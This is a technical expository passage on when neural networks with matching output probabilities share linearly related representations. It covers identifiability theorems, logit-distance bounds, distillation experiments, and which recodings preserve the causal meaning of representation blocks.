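Suppose two models have two-dimensional activations and assign the same probabilities to three tokens. In the first model, the tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), so the first activation is the log-odds of the first token against the third, and the second activation is the log-odds of the second token against the third. In the second model, the same log-odds are weighted sums of its own activations. The weights come from subtracting the third token's vector from each of the other two, so they are the same for every text. The first model's activations are therefore a linear function of the second's. This function is invertible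 if the second model's two difference vectors are linearly independent.

With n activations, the proof needs n pairs of tokens whose difference vectors are linearly independent. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition. It requires at least n + 1 tokens, which language models easily have. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, and its smallest version has 768 activations. Adding the same vector to every token vector also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it changes every score for a given text by the same amount.

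The two models can have different architectures and any number of layers, but the theorem covers only the activations just before the last step. Roeder and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, measuring how well linear maps could align the activations of each pair of models. Correlations were much higher in the last layer than in three earlier ones. The theorem does not strictly apply to these models, because they differ in width and do not give identical probabilities, so the result shows a tendency we would expect from the theory.

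### Models of different sizes

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removed the diversity condition and the requirement that both models have the same number of activations. If a model has three activations but all its token vectors have 0 as their third coordinate, the third activation has no effect on the probabilities. Another model with the same probabilities could hold anything there, including a non-linear function of the other two activations. Marconato and colleagues proved that two models give the same probabilities exactly when an invertible linear map connects the parts of their representations that affect the dot products, so these parts have the same number of dimensions in both models.

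They then asked which linear properties every such model must share. One is whether the model linearly represents a question, such as "What is the written language?" asked after the text "All roads lead to Rome". It does if one fixed linear map, plus a constant, turns its activations for any text into its activations for that text followed by the question, counting only the parts of the activations that affect the answer. If this holds in one model, and involves only activations that affect the probabilities, it holds in every model with the same probabilities. A linear probe on the text's activations can then predict the answer in all of these models or in none.

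Two models can give the same probabilities even though vectors that are parallel in one are not parallel in the other. In many models, the difference between the token vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is roughly parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that when two such differences are parallel, the log-odds between the first two words are a constant multiple of the log-odds between the other two, whatever the preceding text. But the log-odds determine only the part of each difference that lies in the space spanned by the model's activations. If the third activation is always 0, a model with the parallel differences (1, 2, 0) and (2, 4, 0) gives the same probabilities as one with (1, 2, 0) and (2, 4, 7), which are not parallel.

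### Nearly equal probabilities

Two separately trained models never give exactly the same probabilities, so it matters whether the theorem still roughly holds when their probabilities are close. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the difference in log-probability, weighted by the first model's probabilities. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence and still have activations that no linear map can align.

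Nielsen and colleagues construct a model that arranges the labels' vectors around the origin and places each input's activations closest to the vector of its correct label. A second model uses the same arrangement with the labels shuffled. Lengthening the vectors makes both models almost certain of the same correct answer, so the divergence between their outputs approaches zero, but it doesn't change their activations. Increasing the vectors' length from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the two models' activations, which is 1 when a linear map turns one set into the other, never rose above 0.001.

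They also found a shuffled arrangement in practice. In one classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the cluster for trucks lay between those for cars and ships, and in a retrained copy it lay between those for cars and horses. The two models had nearly the same test loss, and their representations had a canonical correlation of 0.55. This shows that equally good models can have different representations, but the KL divergence between these two was about 1.1, so it doesn't show that models with nearly identical distributions can.

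The difficulty comes from unlikely tokens. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, the difference adds only about six millionths to the KL divergence between the models. But the token's log-odds relative to a likely token differ by 6.9, and the linear theorem relies on log-odds.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, therefore measured closeness by the scores themselves. They subtract the average score across tokens, take the squared difference between the two models' scores, and average it over inputs to get d². They proved that

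mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(nμ),

where n is the number of activations and μ is the variance of the first model's scores along the weakest of the n directions in which they vary. A small KL divergence also limits d², but only if every token's probability is at least some number τ, and then only by a factor of 4(log τ)²/τ. With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million.

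The difference affects distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. Nielsen and colleagues trained teachers to recognise 33 classes and 33 attributes, such as crest colour, in pictures of birds. They then trained students to match the teachers' class predictions, using either the KL divergence or the difference in scores, and tested whether linear probes could read the attributes from the last layer.

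| Network | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student, KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute difference in scores | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student, squared difference in scores | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

Guessing the attribute would be right 3% of the time. The KL students classified birds slightly better than their teachers but lost nearly all the linearly readable attributes. The students that matched scores still fell well short of their teachers on attributes. So two networks can give very similar answers without sharing a feature such as crest colour. Nobody has yet run this comparison on language models.

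### Axes, angles and subspaces

Two models with identical next-token probabilities can have last-layer activations that differ by an invertible linear map, and such a map can change much of what researchers say about features. The map that turns (a, b) into (a + b, b) sends the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. A model's next-token probabilities therefore don't determine whether two features in its last layer are perpendicular, the cosine similarity of two directions, or which axes are the right ones. They do determine the relations that every invertible linear map preserves, at least for activations that affect the output. Planes stay planes, parallel lines stay parallel, and a variable that can be read with a linear probe before the map can be read with another linear probe after it.

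The neuron axes may still be meaningful. The rotation tests on neurons showed that trained networks have some privileged axes, but these result from the architecture and the training, and two models can have different privileged axes while giving the same probabilities. In the last layer, the dot product gives a reason to prefer linear alignment maps, but the theorem does not establish that they are the right choice elsewhere in a network. Extending the theorem to earlier layers is still an open problem, as Nielsen and colleagues noted in 2025.

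An interchange intervention sets one variable and leaves the others unchanged, so the experimenter has to know which part of the representation to hold fixed. Knowing that the variable can be read out linearly isn't enough to identify that part.

### Changes within and between blocks

A variable may need several coordinates, as the days of the week do when they lie on a circle. Some methods for recovering factors identify only groups of coordinates, called blocks. An additive decoder, for example, decodes each block separately and adds the results to reconstruct an observation. Under suitable conditions, its blocks are identifiable up to their order and any invertible change within each one. In sparse autoencoders, some latents differ between seeds but span similar subspaces, which suggests a comparable ambiguity.

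In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) ask which changes of representation preserve the causal meaning of blocks. They start with a causal model whose variables are the coordinates of a representation. The coordinates are divided into blocks, one for each high-level concept, which serve as the cells of a constructive abstraction. An invertible map T then translates the model and its interventions into new coordinates.

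They proved that T preserves every constructive abstraction built on the blocks exactly when it consists of an invertible change within each block, followed by a reordering of the coordinates. The reordering may separate a block's coordinates, as long as the researcher tracks their new positions and the coordinates that trade places have the same possible values. The changes within blocks can be arbitrarily non-linear.

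These maps are safe because setting a block to fixed values still means setting the moved block to fixed values, and one can still read the concept by undoing the reordering and the change within the block, then applying the old rule. To show that no other map is safe, Zaghw and colleagues use the most detailed abstraction, in which each concept's value is the complete content of its block. If this abstraction still holds under T, each old block must be computable from its own group of new coordinates. Since T is reversible, no two values of that group can give the same old block, so T can only have changed each block internally and moved its coordinates.

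An experimenter should set whole blocks, because a single coordinate inside a block has no fixed causal meaning. In the earlier weekday example, copying only Wednesday's first coordinate into Monday gave a point near the centre of the circle. Another network might store the same circle rotated by 90 degrees, with Monday at (0, 1) and Wednesday at (−0.97, −0.22). The same swap there gives (−0.97, 1), which lies roughly in the direction of Tuesday. Copying both coordinates gives Wednesday in both networks.

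### A recoding that mixes blocks

Zaghw and colleagues illustrate the other case with two binary variables, x₁ and x₂, each a block and a concept of its own. The recoding is

y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂, and y₂ = x₂.

Suppose we set x₁ to 0:

| x₁, x₂ before | y₁, y₂ before | x₁, x₂ after | y₁, y₂ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

The intervention that sets x₁ to a constant in the old coordinates copies y₂ into y₁ in the new ones, so it is not a hard intervention on either y₁ or y₂. The first concept must now be read from both y₁ and y₂, and the second from y₂, so the concepts no longer have separate blocks. The recoded model still predicts the result of every translated intervention exactly. Almost the same recoding separates the "both relations" algorithm from the circuit that stores its answer.

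The linear maps between language models that assign the same probabilities usually mix blocks too. The map from (a, b) to (a + b, b) adds the second coordinate to the first, so if each coordinate is treated as a block in both models, the blocks do not correspond. The abstraction carries over only if the map is also applied to the subspaces, which puts the second model's blocks along (1, 0) and (1, 1).

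A map outside the safe class may still preserve a particular abstraction. Suppose four binary variables form the blocks (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄), and each concept is the XOR of its block. A recoding replaces x₁ with x₁ XOR x₃ and x₂ with x₂ XOR x₃. This mixes the blocks, but x₃ cancels in the XOR of the first two new coordinates, which therefore still equals the first concept. Setting the old first block to (1, 0) now sets the new one to (1, 0) or (0, 1), depending on x₃, and both represent the same value of the concept. The theorem concerns what is guaranteed for every abstraction, so a recoding that preserves one concept may still mix the blocks.

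### Moving an intervention between networks

To test this on learned representations, Zaghw and colleagues generated data from two pairs of numbers, (s₁, u₁) and (s₂, u₂). The concepts were s₁ and s₂, while u₁ and u₂ were details that an intervention should leave unchanged. They computed a few products and squares within each pair and mixed everything into ten observed values. Autoencoders with additive decoders then compressed these values into two blocks of two coordinates each.

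The researchers trained one reference autoencoder and ten others from different seeds, and kept those with a reconstruction error of at most 0.01, where always predicting the average gives an error of 1. The reference and four of the ten met this threshold. The other six had errors of about 0.1.

To set s₁ to a chosen value, they moved the matching block in the reference autoencoder to the nearest point where a fitted linear readout gave that value. They used the nearest point because many points in the block share the same s₁. They then translated the edited block into each of the other autoencoders, using a linear map plus a constant, fitted on observations that both networks had encoded. They decoded the result and compared it with the observation the true process would have produced if only s₁ had changed. They did the same for s₂, with 5,000 interventions on each concept.

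The reference network's errors were about 0.007, which its ordinary reconstruction error can account for. The four recipient networks had errors of 0.009 to 0.012, exceeding their own reconstruction errors by 0.002 to 0.004. The interventions therefore kept nearly all of their meaning when transferred between networks. But the design made this easier than it would be in a language model, because the decoder had the same additive structure as the data and the researchers used the true values of s₁ and s₂ to identify which block held which concept.

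The theorem also assumes that the blocks and the abstraction are given, which the XOR example shows is a substantial assumption. Applying that recoding twice restores the original values, so a researcher who had started with y₁ and y₂ as the blocks would find that switching to x₁ and x₂ destroys the match. The theorem would support that conclusion equally well. Zaghw and colleagues list finding the blocks among the main open problems.
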